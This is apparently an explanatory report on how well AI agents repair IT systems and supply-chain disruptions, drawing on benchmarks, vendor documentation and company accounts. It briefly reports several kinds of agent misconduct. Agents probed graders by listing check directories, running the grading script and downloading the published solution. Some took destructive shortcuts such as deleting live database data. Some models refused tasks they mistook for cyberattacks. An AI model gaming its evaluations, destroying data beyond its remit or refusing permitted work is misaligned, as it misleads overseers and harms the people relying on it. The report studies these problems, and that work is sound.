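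Agents sometimes look for ways around the tests that grade them. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model screen 16,511 commands that agents had run on the test systems, and kept 27 findings of risky behaviour. In 22 of these, the agent was probing the test, mostly by listing the directories that held the checks. One agent ran the grading script, and another downloaded the published solution twice. Gao and colleagues disclosed these runs and left them in their results.

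In a real company, the equivalent of a weak test is an alarm that clears while customers still get errors. A dashboard that counts cleared alarms as successes would show a high success rate for the restart loop.

ITBench-AA, a later offshoot of ITBench, avoids the problem by testing only diagnosis, on recorded data. Claude Opus 4.7 leads with 47%, according to a report on Hugging Face. Agents lose points for naming causes beyond the real one, so the scores are hard to compare with SREGym's. Longer investigations did not reliably improve scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while the much cheaper Gemma 4 31B averaged 58 turns and scored 37%.

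### Newer models and stricter checks

The models in SREGym date from early 2026, and InfraBench gives an idea of how much newer models have improved. Its 12 tasks include restoring power to a server, recovering a database and setting up a storage cluster. Gao and colleagues gave 18 combinations of agent and model three attempts at each task, with full administrator rights and usually 30 minutes.

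Five of the combinations use Claude Code, so the model is the main difference between them. Claude Code completed 36.1% of attempts perfectly with Sonnet 4.6, which SREGym also tested. It reached 63.9% with Sonnet 5, 72.2% with Opus 5, and 77.8% with Fable 5, the best result of any combination. SREGym's figures therefore probably understate what current agents can do, but doubling them would not give a reliable estimate, because the tasks differ and this set has only 12.

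InfraBench also scores parts of a repair separately, which shows differences that a single pass rate would hide. Across all combinations, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of those on durability, such as whether the repair survived a restart, and 38.9% of those on cleanup. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it can't be treated as a general rate.

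One of the two reproduces an incident at a university computing centre. After someone rebuilt a server, its identity no longer matched the central registry, and users couldn't get their data. Some agents stopped when they saw the status "approved", although the registry still held the old key. Others fixed the key but made another server unreachable, which created a new incident. The strongest attempts restored everything but left the incident marked as open, which is a nuisance for the next engineer. Only one attempt in the whole study closed the incident completely.

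An agent can damage a system just by inspecting it. In the database task, the data needed for recovery was in a log file, and opening the database could make the software clear that log. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once. A few others took destructive shortcuts, such as deleting live copies of a database's data or wiping a machine to make it rejoin its cluster. Such an agent can leave a system that looks healthy but has lost data.

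Incident-Arena, by Fu and colleagues, has stricter checks. Its 20 tasks run on an online shop, a chat service and an ERP system, and the agent gets narrow permissions and one hour. Afterward, the test measures errors and delays under fresh traffic for three minutes. It then restarts the affected service or repeats the event that triggered the fault, and checks that the agent stayed within its permissions and left protected data intact. A fix that relies on a restart loop or an emptied queue should fail these checks. The best combination passed 64.3% of its runs. Some of the failures may be refusals by models that mistook the task for a cyberattack, since a run counts as failed after three retries.

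Repairs get harder when incidents overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on faults that keep occurring, with noisy alerts, while the agent is still working on earlier ones. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100 on a combined measure. As the load grew, agents often located the faults but rarely repaired them in time. An agent that succeeds on one incident at a time may therefore do much worse when several overlap, which is when a company most needs help.

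Practice on similar incidents may save time without making an agent more accurate. *Exo* (2026) describes an agent that worked through 21 SREGym incidents with feedback and was then given 20 new ones from the same fault families. It had built a tool that collects the usual evidence in one step. Its median diagnosis time fell from 81 to 53 seconds and its average cost per incident from $0.89 to $0.58, while its accuracy stayed about the same.

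Few of these tests include human results on the same problems. One exception is DBA-Bench, a test of database repair cited by Fu and colleagues, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%. That gap is far wider than one would expect from the other results, and it may well be narrower for the newest models.

### What operators report

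Operators can test agents on real incidents, which benchmarks lack. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, has published figures for two of its own systems. *KRCA* (2026) reports tests of one of them on failures collected from production. The system's top answer identified the right service in 88% of cases and the right type of failure in 79%. With a different pair of models, the figures were 70% and 60%.

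*Bian Que* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works on Kuaishou's shopping search. The paper reports 80% accuracy in finding root causes, 75% fewer alerts, and an average time to resolve incidents that fell by more than half. Engineers with fewer alerts to read would work faster anyway, so these numbers don't show how much the diagnoses contributed to the faster resolution.

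Both accuracy figures are higher than the best diagnosis rate in SREGym. That could be because a company's new failures resemble its earlier ones and its agent can use the staff's handbook. But the company also decides which incidents to count, what makes a diagnosis correct and whether to publish the result. Both figures measure diagnosis, not how often an agent acting alone would have repaired the fault.

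Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, reviewed research on the reliability of cloud systems and found that every production report on an operations agent came from the operator that had built it. None of the reports had been independently replicated, and they share no common benchmark. The review is limited because its single author used a language model to screen the studies and relied mostly on their abstracts. Still, the Kuaishou reports and Somarouthu's account of Kiro fit this pattern.

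Figures on adoption are scarcer and mostly come from vendors. The maker of Devin, an AI agent for software engineering, advertises that the company Modal uses it to investigate 80% of its incidents before an engineer opens the thread. This figure doesn't measure whether the investigations reach the right conclusion, and it doesn't cover repairs. It is compatible with Auvik's survey, in which 5% of IT professionals called AI core to their operations, because a company can let an agent read every alert without relying on it to fix anything.

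## How would an agent repair a supply-chain disruption?

A repair agent in a supply chain would follow the same six steps as one in IT, but mostly in business systems such as ERP and CRM. It would read a delay notice, find out which orders depend on the late goods, compare ways to cover the gap, and then change orders and delivery dates. Software companies sell or have announced tools for most of these steps, but in most of their products a person still makes the decision. The evidence is mainly vendors' documentation and small simulations.

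### A late shipment, step by step

Take a factory that has 2,600 units of a part in stock and uses 200 a day. The next shipment is due on day 10. Today, on day 0, the supplier emails to say that it will arrive on day 22. (The example and its numbers are illustrative.)

The agent first has to recognise a supplier's email as a delay notice and match it to an order. Microsoft's *Procurement Agent overview* describes an agent that does this in Dynamics 365, the company's ERP software. It sorts suppliers' emails into confirmations, requested changes, rejections and everything else. For a requested change, it finds the purchase order and shows the old and new values side by side. If the supplier delays the whole order, the agent applies the delay to each item's line unless the email gives a different date for that line.

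Next, the agent looks for everything that depends on the late parts. An ERP system can link supply to demand through marking, which explicitly reserves certain supply for a certain order, or pegging, where the planning software works out the link. Microsoft has its agent follow both kinds of link to customers' orders, production orders and transfers between warehouses, then check the result against confirmed deliveries and projected stock.

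In the example, the stock runs out at the end of day 13 (2,600 / 200). That is nine days before the new delivery date, so the factory will be short of 9 × 200 = 1,800 parts. Microsoft's agent plots projected stock before and after the change as two lines on a graph. It flags the dates when the second line falls below the safety stock (the reserve a company tries to keep) or below zero. With a safety stock of 500, it would flag days 11 and 14. Both dates depend on the records being right. If 400 of the 2,600 parts are damaged and nobody has recorded the damage, the factory stops two days earlier than the graph shows.

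The agent then checks the CRM system to find which customers the shortage would hurt, such as a hospital that was promised a delivery before it opens. Microsoft has a separate set of agent tools for customer service. *Selecting & securing the right MCP server for Dynamics 365*, a guide by the consultancy TTEC Digital, describes them as covering customer cases, background on the customer and help with emails. Customer information matters for allocation, which means deciding who gets the remaining parts. The factory has enough parts for 13 days of production, and it could reserve some for the hospital and let a less urgent customer wait.

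### Comparing the options

Suppose the supplier can send 1,800 parts by air for an extra $6 each, and the factory loses $25 of margin on every part it lacks. Air freight costs 1,800 × $6 = $10,800. Doing nothing costs 1,800 × $25 = $45,000. Flying the parts in saves $34,200.

The loss is $45,000 only if every missing part is a lost sale. Some customers would probably wait, which would make the loss smaller, but air freight is still cheaper as long as the factory would lose more than 24% of the sales (6/25). A bigger uncertainty is whether the supplier has parts to fly. It may have more in its warehouse if the ship is late, but none if its machine has broken down. The email gives a new date but no cause, so the agent also has to find the cause here, and may need to ask the supplier.

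A real comparison has many more options, such as a split delivery, a transfer from another plant, a substitute part or a different production schedule, and each affects other orders. Language models are a poor choice for calculating these effects directly. In an overview of agents in manufacturing, *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) describes *OptiGuide*, a system that combines a language model with an optimisation solver (software that searches for the best plan within given limits). The language model translates a question such as "what if the shipment arrives on day 22?" into a change to the solver's inputs, then explains the plan the solver returns.

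Sometimes no workable recovery plan exists. *CASCADE* (2026) simulated a supply network and removed one supplier at a time, in 84 scenarios. The remaining companies could exceed their normal capacity by up to 30%, at 50% extra cost per unit. Both planning methods tested found a feasible recovery in 73 scenarios, but at least one failed to in the other 11 (13%). A better agent can't repair a shortage if nobody has the capacity to make the missing goods, although it can still warn customers earlier.

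Once someone has chosen air freight, the agent has to record the decision in the relevant systems. It changes the original order's delivery date to day 22, creates an order for the 1,800 parts, updates the allocation and any changed delivery dates, and informs the customers affected. If it stops halfway, the systems hold conflicting information. Even if it makes every change, not everything updates immediately. Microsoft warns that after a purchaser accepts a supplier's new date, the official plan stays the same until the planning software runs again.

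### What if the notice was false?

The supplier's clerk may have typed the wrong order number, or the agent may have matched the email to the wrong order. In either case, the original shipment arrives on day 10 as planned. The factory has spent $10,800 on air freight it didn't need and has 1,800 extra parts, enough for nine days.

If p is the probability that the notice is true, air freight pays on average when p × $45,000 is more than $10,800, or when p is above 24%. An agent could therefore be right to act on a notice that is probably false. The 24% threshold assumes that a false alarm costs only the freight bill. Suppose the agent also told customers that their orders would be late, and the company lost $20,000 because some of them bought elsewhere. Acting on a false notice would then cost $30,800, while acting on a true one would still save $34,200. The threshold would rise to 30,800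 / (30,800 + 34,200), or about 47%.

If air freight takes three days, the factory can also wait until day 10 to see whether the ship arrives and still get the parts before the stock runs out. It might even find out today whether the ship will arrive in time by calling the carrier. An agent that compares only $10,800 with $45,000 would book the flight at once and miss both cheaper options.

### Disruptions beyond direct suppliers

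An agent can easily start from a delay notice because the supplier names the order. Starting is harder when the only sign of trouble is a news report about a company the factory has never dealt with. Planners call direct suppliers Tier 1, their suppliers Tier 2, and so on. *Automating Supply Chain Disruption Monitoring via an Agentic AI Approach* (AlMahri, Xu and Brintrup, 2026) cites research finding that more than a third of disruptions start beyond Tier 1, where most companies have little information.

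Their system tries to connect such news to a company's own suppliers. It has seven agents, all using the language model GPT-4o, which mostly work in sequence:

1. The monitoring agent reads an article and extracts the type of disruption and the countries, industries and companies involved.
2. The query agent looks these up in a map of supplier relationships and traces every affected chain, down to Tier 4.
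3. The product agent searches the web for what each company in the chain supplies to the next.
4. The risk agent uses a fixed formula to score the direct suppliers.
5. The visualiser draws the affected network.
6. The "chief supply chain officer" agent recommends replacing a supplier, watching it more closely or carrying on as normal, and a person reviews the plan.
7. The sourcing agent searches for replacement suppliers and checks the map to see whether they depend on the same source of trouble. A person reviews these too.

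The risk score is

R = 0.35B + 0.25D + 0.20C + 0.10N + 0.10T

B measures how many companies behind the supplier the disruption affects, giving more weight to closer ones. D is the supplier's dependency ratio, C is how critical the affected companies are, N is how central the supplier is in the network, and T is how many tiers deep the disruption reaches. A score of 0.6 or more means "replace", and 0.45 to 0.59 means "monitor". For example, a supplier with B = 0.8, D = 0.6, C = 0.5, N = 0.4 and T = 0.5 scores 0.62, so the system recommends replacing it. If D were 0.4, the score would be 0.57 and the system would recommend monitoring it. The formula doesn't include the stock on hand or the cost of switching, the factors that decided the late-shipment example.

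AlMahri and colleagues tested the system on 30 invented scenarios for Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and BMW. The disruption reached the carmaker's suppliers in 23 of them. Experts did the same tasks by hand to provide the correct answers. The F1 score combines precision P (the share of the agent's answers that are correct) and recall R (the share of the correct answers that it finds) as 2PR/(P + R), so 1 is perfect. The monitoring agent scored 0.991, the query agent 0.980 and the risk agent 0.962. The agent that recommends actions scored 0.899, below the range of 0.962 to 0.991 in the paper's abstract.

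The 0.899 measures how reliably the agent follows a rule, not whether its recommendations were good, because the experts derived the "correct" decisions from the same thresholds that the agent had to apply. People who graded its written analysis of the affected network gave it only 0.317 out of 1 for accuracy. The researchers did not score the sourcing agent, the one that looks for an actual repair.

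An error at the start can also make a real disruption look harmless. If the monitoring agent extracts the wrong names, the query agent finds no affected chains, the risk agent has nothing to score, and the system reports no suppliers at risk. A manager would see much the same result if the event didn't affect the company.

On average, the full analysis took 3.83 minutes and cost $0.08. AlMahri and colleagues compare this time with a survey in which companies took five days to respond to a disruption, and claim a reduction of about three orders of magnitude. But the 3.83 minutes cover only the steps from feeding in an article to getting a recommendation, not noticing the news, getting approval or arranging a new supply. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the analysis doesn't have to be the slow part of the response.

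In a case study of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the map showed no direct Mercedes-Benz suppliers in either country. The system still found that Johnson Matthey, which supplies Mercedes-Benz directly with catalysts, depended on the Russian mining company Norilsk Nickel, which produces palladium. It suggested the Belgian company Umicore as an alternative and found no Russian suppliers in Umicore's supply chain. However, the input was an encyclopaedia article about the invasion, so the case study doesn't test whether the system would have spotted the problem early.

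The result also depends on the map, which has to exist before the agents start. AlMahri and colleagues write that a typical carmaker has hundreds of direct suppliers, but their map has only 34 for Tesla, 33 for Mercedes-Benz and 19 for BMW. Finding no Russian suppliers behind Umicore on such a map is weak evidence that there are none. Companies can buy supplier data or try to build the map with agents, but this is also difficult. *Helicase* (2026) presents a system for building such maps from company filings, product pages and social media. It reports that leading language models and existing agent systems failed when they had to infer a supply chain's structure from scattered sources.

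### What Microsoft, SAP and Blue Yonder offer

Vendors often describe functions available today alongside those planned for the next few years. The table covers products with a documented role in the repair steps. SAP and Microsoft sell ERP software, while Blue Yonder specialises in planning, warehouse and transport software.

| Product | What it does | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Procurement Agent | Reads suppliers' emails and shows which orders and stock a change affects | Purchaser | Preview |
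| Microsoft's ERP connection for agents | Lets a customer's own agent read, create, change and delete records | Depends on how the customer builds the agent | Available |
| SAP Production Planning and Operations Agent | Flags missing materials, suggests workarounds and releases production orders | Planner | Available |
| SAP Supply Chain Orchestration | Traces risks across supplier tiers and compares responses | Managers | Announced in 2025 and shown in a demonstration |
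| Blue Yonder Inventory Ops Agent | Finds mismatches between supply and demand and suggests fixes | Planner | Available |
| Blue Yonder Warehouse Operations Agent | Recommends corrective actions and releases work to the warehouse floor | Software, for releasing work | Available |

With Microsoft's ready-made agent, a purchaser reviews each proposed change before Microsoft's software applies it to the order, and follow-up emails go out automatically only if an administrator turns that on. Microsoft says it tested the agent on demonstration data but gives no success rate. It tells users to check every email and all data the agent extracts.

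Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about who cancels an order that the supplier can't fulfil. *Explain the capabilities of the Supplier Communications Agent*, a training page, says the agent does, while the product overview leaves cancellation to the purchaser. A customer should find out which is true before switching the agent on. If the agent misread a partial refusal as a complete one and cancelled the order, the customer would also lose the goods that the supplier could still deliver.

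The ERP connection gives an agent much more power. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to data and tools. The connection's first version, in 2025, had 13 fixed tools, according to Microsoft. The current version lets an agent work with records directly, open forms and press the buttons on them, or run code that a developer has made available. Microsoft says this gives the agent access to "nearly any function that's available to a user through the application interface". A security role limits which records and functions the agent can reach, and some forms for managing users and permissions are off limits. But a role that allows an agent to change purchase orders doesn't require approval for each change. AWS's IT repair agent has that approval step built in, but here the customer has to add it, either in the agent or in the company's approval process.

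The connection doesn't support attachments, so an agent would need another way to get a customs certificate attached to an order. The connection also can't filter a list on a form for dates before or after a given day, but the agent can query the data directly instead.

At SAP, the clearest example of an agent carrying out a decision is in production planning. According to SAP's *Production Planning and Operations Agent*, the agent checks materials, capacity and scheduling, and suggests other components or dates if something is missing. Once the planner approves the order, the agent releases it, which puts it in the same category as IT agents that act after approval.

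SAP's Supply Chain Orchestration is meant to cover more of the repair, including suppliers beyond Tier 1. In *Orchestrating Supply Chains Through Cloud-Based Business Networks and Generative and Agentic AI* (2025), SAP promised that the software would turn signals from inside and outside a company into prioritised actions. SAP later demonstrated it on a hypothetical 200% US tariff on drugs and medical devices, according to *SAP Supply Chain Orchestration Takes Aim at Disconnected Decision Making*, a report from ASUG, an SAP users' group. The software estimated that $22.7 million in revenue was at risk and offered three responses: change suppliers, absorb the cost or pass it on to customers. Managers would choose one, and agents would do the routine work. The demonstration doesn't show whether the software's estimates are accurate.

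Blue Yonder's inventory agent suggests fixes, such as a different source of supply, and passes them to partners, according to Supply Chain Digital's *Blue Yonder Unveils Five AI Agents to Upgrade Supply Chains*. Its transport agent answers questions and reports on bad weather and shipments that the software can't route. The warehouse agent goes further, "autonomously streaming work to the floor", in Blue Yonder's words. Choosing which orders workers pick next is a narrow decision inside one building, and a supervisor can judge it within the hour.

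The forecasts go beyond these functions. Microsoft's *From intelligence to impact* repeats a prediction by the research company Gartner that by 2031, 60% of supply-chain disruptions will be resolved without human intervention. SAP (2026) announced "Autonomous Supply Chain Management", which it plans to release in stages during 2026, but promised that people would remain in control. Hagen Heubach, who heads supply-chain marketing at SAP, writes that 90% of AI use cases are stuck in pilot projects and that companies will reach autonomy step by step. One of his success stories is a car-electronics company that cut its response time to disruptions by about 95%. He credits the gain not to an agent but to centralising the ordering of electronics for some 30 plants and redesigning the company's crisis procedures.

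### Why it is harder than repairing an IT system

An IT agent can often check a repair within minutes. In the late-shipment example, the factory learns on day 10 whether the notice was true, and it may not know before day 13 whether air freight has prevented a stoppage. A purchasing agent therefore has little room for the trial and error that let agents in SREGym fix faults they had misdiagnosed. If it needed several attempts, the factory could run out of stock before the second had failed, and the company would pay for each one.

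An IT agent can also query the systems it is repairing, but a supply-chain agent has to ask other organisations, such as the supplier, the shipping company and the customs office, which may answer late or not at all. A supplier that fears losing an order has a reason to understate a delay. Even a correct plan needs these organisations' agreement. AlMahri and colleagues estimate that finding and vetting a replacement supplier normally takes three to five days. An agent can speed up the search, but a change of supplier may still need official approval in regulated industries such as medicines and defence.

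The largest difference from IT repair is that mistakes are harder to undo. An engineer can often restore the previous version of a program, and a purchaser can change a date in the ERP system back just as quickly. But changing the record doesn't bring back an aircraft that has already left, or parts that the supplier sold to someone else after a cancellation. The company would need a compensating action, such as returning surplus parts for a credit, which requires the supplier's consent and may recover only some of the money.

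Some steps in a supply-chain repair are easy to reverse. An agent can ask for an air-freight quote, simulate a new delivery date or reserve stock in another warehouse, and a planner can cancel any of these the same day at little cost. Booking the flight, cancelling an order and telling a customer that a delivery will be late are much harder to reverse.

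## How well do agents manage supply chains in tests and in use?

In the best-known supply-chain simulation, teams of AI agents have had much lower costs than teams of students. But the same agents can do well in one run and badly in the next, and the simulation leaves out much of what makes real disruptions hard to repair. Companies such as AstraZeneca and Coca-Cola's largest African bottler have begun to use agents in their supply chains. Their public accounts contain almost no measurements and mostly describe agents that advise people or act after approval.

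### The beer game

Jay Forrester developed the beer distribution game at MIT in the 1950s to explain puzzling swings in production at General Electric. Four players (a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory) form a chain. Every week, customers buy beer from the retailer, each player below the factory decides how much to order from the next player up, and the factory decides how much to brew. Orders and shipments take time to arrive, and players pay for both the stock they hold and the orders they can't fill. They can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

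People usually play the game badly. When customers start buying a little more, the retailer orders some extra as a buffer. The wholesaler assumes demand has risen for good and orders even more, and so on up to the factory. The extra beer arrives weeks later, when nobody needs it. This pattern, in which orders vary more at each step from the customer back to the suppliers, is called the bullwhip effect. According to *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, the name comes from executives at Procter & Gamble. Sales of the company's Pampers nappies were fairly constant, but retailers' orders fluctuated, and wholesalers' orders to Procter & Gamble fluctuated more.

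### Why orders vary more than sales

The bullwhip effect doesn't require panic. In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000), the same researchers showed that a perfectly orderly retailer causes it too. Their retailer forecasts weekly demand as the average of the last p weeks. Each week it orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to a target that covers L weeks of forecast demand. L is the lead time, counted so that an order placed at the end of week t arrives at the start of week t + L. If D is customer demand and q is the retailer's order, then

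Var(q) / Var(D) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 4 and p = 8, the right side is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the variance of orders is at least 2.5 times the variance of demand.

To see where the 2.5 comes from, suppose customers buy 10 extra cases in one week. The retailer replaces those 10. Its eight-week average also rises by 10/8 = 1.25 cases, which raises the four-week target by 5, so it orders 15 extra cases in total. Eight weeks later, that week drops out of the average, the target falls by 5, and the retailer orders 5 fewer cases than it otherwise would. Each week's demand therefore affects orders twice, once multiplied by 1.5 and once by −0.5. If demand is independent from week to week, the variance of orders is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5 times the variance of demand.

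If a retailer averages over 16 weeks instead of eight, the bound falls to about 1.6, because one unusual week changes the forecast less. With the eight-week average, doubling the lead time to eight weeks raises the bound to 5.

The formula assumes a single retailer and a single manufacturer, with a fixed lead time. It also assumes that demand is independent from week to week and symmetric around its average, and that customers wait when the retailer runs out. The retailer can return surplus stock for free, which is unusual, but Chen and colleagues report that simulations without free returns gave similar results.

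The assumption of a fixed lead time matters more for repair. Michna (2014), in *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure*, calls it unrealistic for many supply chains. With a fixed lead time, a retailer can almost eliminate the bullwhip effect by averaging demand over a very long period, but if it also has to forecast the lead time, errors in that forecast keep the effect going. A late shipment is a change in lead time, so the formula probably understates the bullwhip effect during a disruption.

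The effect also compounds along the chain. Simchi-Levi, one of the four researchers, extends the result to several companies in a row in lecture slides for an MIT course, *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*. When each company forecasts from the orders it receives, the ratios multiply. For four companies with L = 4 and p = 8, the variance of the last company's orders is at least 2.5⁴, or about 39, times that of customer demand. When all four use the retailer's forecast, the lead times add up to 16 weeks and the ratio is 1 + 2(16)/8 + 2(16²)/8² = 13. Sharing the forecast therefore removes about two-thirds of the variance, but the last company's orders still vary much more than customer demand.

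### Agents against students

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2025), had language models play the game. Four agents running on the same model took the four roles, and each placed its weekly order using only its own information. The researchers compared the agents' costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech undergraduates, who had played under the same conditions in 12 groups. In the best set-up, agents running Llama 4 Maverick had costs 67% lower than the students'. These agents had the help of extra information, a spending limit and reworded instructions.

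The researchers expanded the work in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026). Without help, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a small model, had costs 77% lower. The best set-up with help had costs 80% lower than the students'.

Older models did much worse, but it is unclear by how much because the 2025 article gives their costs variously as twice, up to five times and ten times those of the students. For GPT-4o mini, twice seems about right, since replacing it with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Microsoft's Phi-4 could not play reliably, failing to give their order in the required format in over 25% of cases.

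Long and colleagues credit the improvement to how the newer models choose their orders. These models often used an order-up-to rule, like the retailer in the formula, while older ones often gave no coherent reason for their orders. That fits with the bullwhip result, since a player who follows the rule still amplifies swings in demand, but less than one who overreacts.

More information did not always lower the agents' costs. When a central program told all four players what customers had bought that week, costs fell for every model, from 7% for Qwen-3 4B to 38% for GPT-4o mini. The researchers then added five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied. GPT-4o mini's costs fell further, to 69% below their original level, but the more advanced models did worse than with the current week's figure alone.

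Giving agents data on stock and goods in transit brought little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse. People seem to respond differently. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which uses language models to rerun studies of human managers, describes a 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue in which players who could see each other's inventory had a weaker bullwhip effect. A dashboard that helps a company's planners may therefore not help its agents.

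The 2026 paper claims that agents can exceed "human experts", but it compares them with undergraduates, who are not professional planners. The game is also decades old and widely taught, so the models' training data probably includes descriptions of it. In the standard version, weekly demand rises once, from four cases to eight, and stays there. An agent that can draw on this information has an advantage that purchasers lack in a real disruption.

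The game also leaves out most of the repair work. No supplier fails or sends a false delay notice, and the players can't negotiate. An agent only names one number a week and never has to trace or change an order in an ERP system. Even the ERP tasks in Incident-Arena, the IT benchmark, involve repairing the software, not rescheduling orders.

Letting agents cooperate may not help either. In *The Collaboration Paradox*, Dhar (2025) simulated a supply chain of cooperating agents and reported a "catastrophic failure mode". Other researchers use the game to study people. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) has language models play people who look ahead to different degrees. This can help explain the bullwhip effect, but it doesn't measure how well an agent could run a company's purchasing.

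### Thirty runs of the same game

Long and colleagues ran the same 25-week game 30 times for each set-up, with the same demand and instructions every time, because an average cost is a poor guide to what will happen the one time a company needs a repair. The last column of the table is the standard deviation divided by the average.

| Agents | Average cost | Most expensive run | Variation between runs |
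|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after special training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The percentages in the paper imply that the average student team cost somewhere between 5,900 and 6,900, depending on which model's figures you work back from. GPT-5 mini beat that comfortably on average, but its worst run cost at least 25% more. (Some student teams surely did worse than their average too, so this doesn't show that the students were more reliable.)

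The researchers call the underlying problem agent bullwhip. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how orders vary within one game, while agent bullwhip concerns how the order a player places in a given week varies across repeated games. Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance grows from one player to the next or from one week to the next. In Qwen-3 4B's games, the retailer's orders in week 15 were nearly the same in every run, but the differences between runs grew at each step up the chain. They also grew over the course of the game.

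The customers didn't cause these differences, because demand was the same in every run. The researchers separate the two sources of variance as follows:

Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

The first term is the variation in orders caused by changes in customer demand D. The second is the variation that the agents cause even when demand is fixed. To isolate the second term, the researchers ran games in which customers bought exactly four cases every week. Orders still varied between runs, and they varied more further up the chain. Sharing demand data, the classic remedy for the bullwhip effect, mainly reduces the first term.

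A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and with 100 answers for every order, and the results varied about as much as before. They conclude that the agents lack a stable rule for ordering, and that this method can't give them one. For example, the agents overreacted to unfilled orders or ignored goods already on the way.

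Suppose a player owes its customer 10 cases and orders 10 to cover them. The next week it still owes 10 because the shipment hasn't arrived, so it orders another 10. If most of the 100 answers leave out the first order, taking a vote among them won't correct the mistake. Small differences early in a game then grow because they change the shortages that the agents overreact to later.

Two other methods worked better. The simpler one limited the agents' total spending to twice total customer demand. It cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, the paper gives a saving of 3% in one place and 22% in another; the table above uses 22%.

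The researchers could set this limit easily because they knew what demand would be, but a company doesn't know this in advance. If it sets the limit too low, the agent can't respond to a real shortage. In the late-shipment example, a spending limit meant to stop panic orders could also block the 1,800 parts that the factory needed by air.

The second method was to train the model further on the game itself, with reinforcement learning. Qwen-3 4B played groups of practice games, and the training made its decisions more likely if they led to lower costs than the same decisions in the rest of the group. The score for a decision is

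A = (r − m) / s

where r is its reward (the costs that followed, with a minus sign), m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. If four games cost 1,000, 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600, the cheapest scores about +1.34 and the most expensive about −1.34. Demand in the practice games varied randomly around different averages, so the model didn't simply memorise the pattern in the test. Training cut the average cost by 40% and halved the variation between runs.

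However, this only worked when the four players trained one shared model. When the researchers trained a separate model for each player on that player's own costs, the results were worse than with no training. They attribute the difference to the system-wide information that the shared model learns from. But in their main results, they also rewarded the shared model based on each player's own costs, so the pooled experience probably helped more than a common goal. To train a shared model, four real companies would have to pool data on their orders and costs, which many would be reluctant to give to their customers and suppliers.

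These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well have lower costs, but that would not mean they are also more consistent. A company that wants an agent to act alone would have to test its consistency with repeated runs on the company's own data.

### What companies report

Coca-Cola Beverages Africa bottles 40% of the ready-to-drink Coca-Cola products sold on the continent and makes more than 1,000 changes to its bottle moulds each year. A change can affect several production lines and the recorded cost of a product. Microsoft's *Accelerate innovation with AI* describes an agent that the bottler uses to manage such changes. When an engineer or planner wants to switch a supplier or a packaging part, the agent finds the affected products and plants, drafts the request and sends it to the right reviewers. Once they approve the request, the agent updates the ERP system.

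This agent acts only after approval, and most of the changes are planned. Microsoft, which sells the software, says steps that used to take days now take "hours or less". It doesn't report the number of requests, the error rate or a comparison with a plant that lacks the agent. A faster process is valuable if a supplier fails and the company needs a substitute part, but Microsoft doesn't describe such a case.

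At a conference in May 2026, Microsoft architect Sachin Gandhi described agents at "Coca-Cola South Africa" that release sales orders, plan loads and routes, and dispatch delivery lorries, according to Allen (2026), in *Event Moment*. An employee sets the goal with an instruction such as "ship all orders in this region", and the agents choose many of the individual actions. Allen doesn't say whether anyone checks those actions before the lorries leave, or how often the agents get them wrong. The example also involves routine delivery, where a good plan is much easier to define than in a shortage.

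The drug company AstraZeneca has the most ambitious stated plan. Arun Krishnan, who runs its global supply, talks of a "self-healing supply chain" in a podcast from Aera Technology, which sells AstraZeneca the decision software. AstraZeneca first used the software to manage transport and to correct the lead times it plans with. The software connects the company's previously separate systems for planning, transport, lead times and risk, so that late freight shows up in the planning system.

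Correct lead times are useful because every forecast of a shortage depends on them. But Krishnan mostly describes software that makes recommendations. People check the recommendations for business sense, and the software then learns from them. He says the company is seeing an impact but gives no figures. The abstract of a Gartner conference session promises "measurable improvements" in cost, carbon footprint and inventory, also without figures.

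Other accounts agree that people still make the decisions at AstraZeneca. OMP, another of its software suppliers, describes planners who run scenarios, deal with exceptions and decide. AstraZeneca said at London Tech Week that it could "eventually" take people out of the loop as its trust in the system grows, according to City AM's *Astrazeneca’s AI push could take humans out of the loop*.

None of these accounts is an independent trial, and none follows an unsupervised agent through a real supply disruption to a verified recovery. They can't show how often such an agent would succeed or how much damage it would do when it failed. A useful trial would need to record the disruptions the agent missed and the unnecessary orders it placed, as well as the time it saved. It would also need to compare these results with, for example, those from similar plants where planners handle disruptions without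 an agent.

### Adoption and opinion

Surveys show wide interest but don't fill this gap. BCG, a consultancy, puts the adoption of AI in supply chains at about 44%, which includes far more than repair agents. Many companies report limited value so far. In planning, respondents most often credited "self-healing master data" with an impact, at about 30%. This software corrects errors in reference records such as product details or lead times. It repairs the data an agent would rely on, a much narrower task than repairing a shortage.

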